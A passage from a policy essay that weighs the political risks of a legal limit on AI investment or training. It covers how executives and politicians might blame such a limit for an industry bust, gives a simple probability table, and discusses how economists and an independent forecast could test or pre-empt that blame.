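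This would give opponents of an AI limit a strong case for repeal. Lost tax revenue helped end Prohibition once the Depression had depleted federal revenue, and the AI industry could promise that repeal would bring back revenue and jobs. That promise might well be false, because lenders who had lost money wouldn't return at once and buyers could get chips from bankrupt companies for less than Nvidia charges. But the government couldn't easily disprove it without trying repeal.

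The government also could not make much use of rescues. A company that failed because of the law would demand compensation, and it would have a better claim to public money than one that failed because it built too much. Its owners would see the conditions attached to any rescue as a second penalty.

A gradual limit might make a bust less likely. In the BIS model, companies overinvest, and a larger boom leads to a deeper bust. If that is right, a cap that slowed the growth of spending over several years would leave less debt to default on. Introducing the cap now would also be safer than waiting until the end of 2027, when AI companies' public debt may be nearly twice as large. But investors might see even a mild cap as the first of many and sell immediately. Even if the cap worked, it would be hard to show that it had prevented a bust.

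### If politicians blame a restriction for the bust

A limit meant to last for years has a fair chance of being in force when a bust happens for unrelated reasons. The calculation below assumes that the chance of a bust is the same each year and that the limit doesn't affect it.

| Chance of a bust each year | Chance of at least one in three years | Chance of at least one in five years |
|---|---|---|
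| 10% | 27% | 41% |
| 20% | 49% | 67% |

If Congress had passed a training limit in September 2026, nearly everyone would have blamed the law for the fall in chip shares that followed, even though the shares fell without one.

Executives would encourage people to blame the limit for the bust, because a chief executive who has built too many data centers would much rather tell shareholders that the government ruined the business than admit to overbuilding. Politicians who had voted against the limit would agree, and some who had voted for it might change sides.

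Economists could partly test the accusation. If lenders were already charging AI companies more before anyone proposed the law, the trouble probably had another cause. If the law covered only American labs and was to blame, their suppliers should do worse than the suppliers of foreign labs. An equal fall in both groups would suggest a common cause, such as interest rates. But a campaign for repeal could start immediately, months before economists finished this analysis.

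Before the limit took effect, legislators could have an independent body, such as the Congressional Budget Office, publish a forecast of AI investment and its financial risks. If that body had already warned of a bust, opponents would find it harder to claim that the law had caused one. A limit that Congress passed after a bust would be even easier to defend, though opponents could still blame it for a slow recovery.
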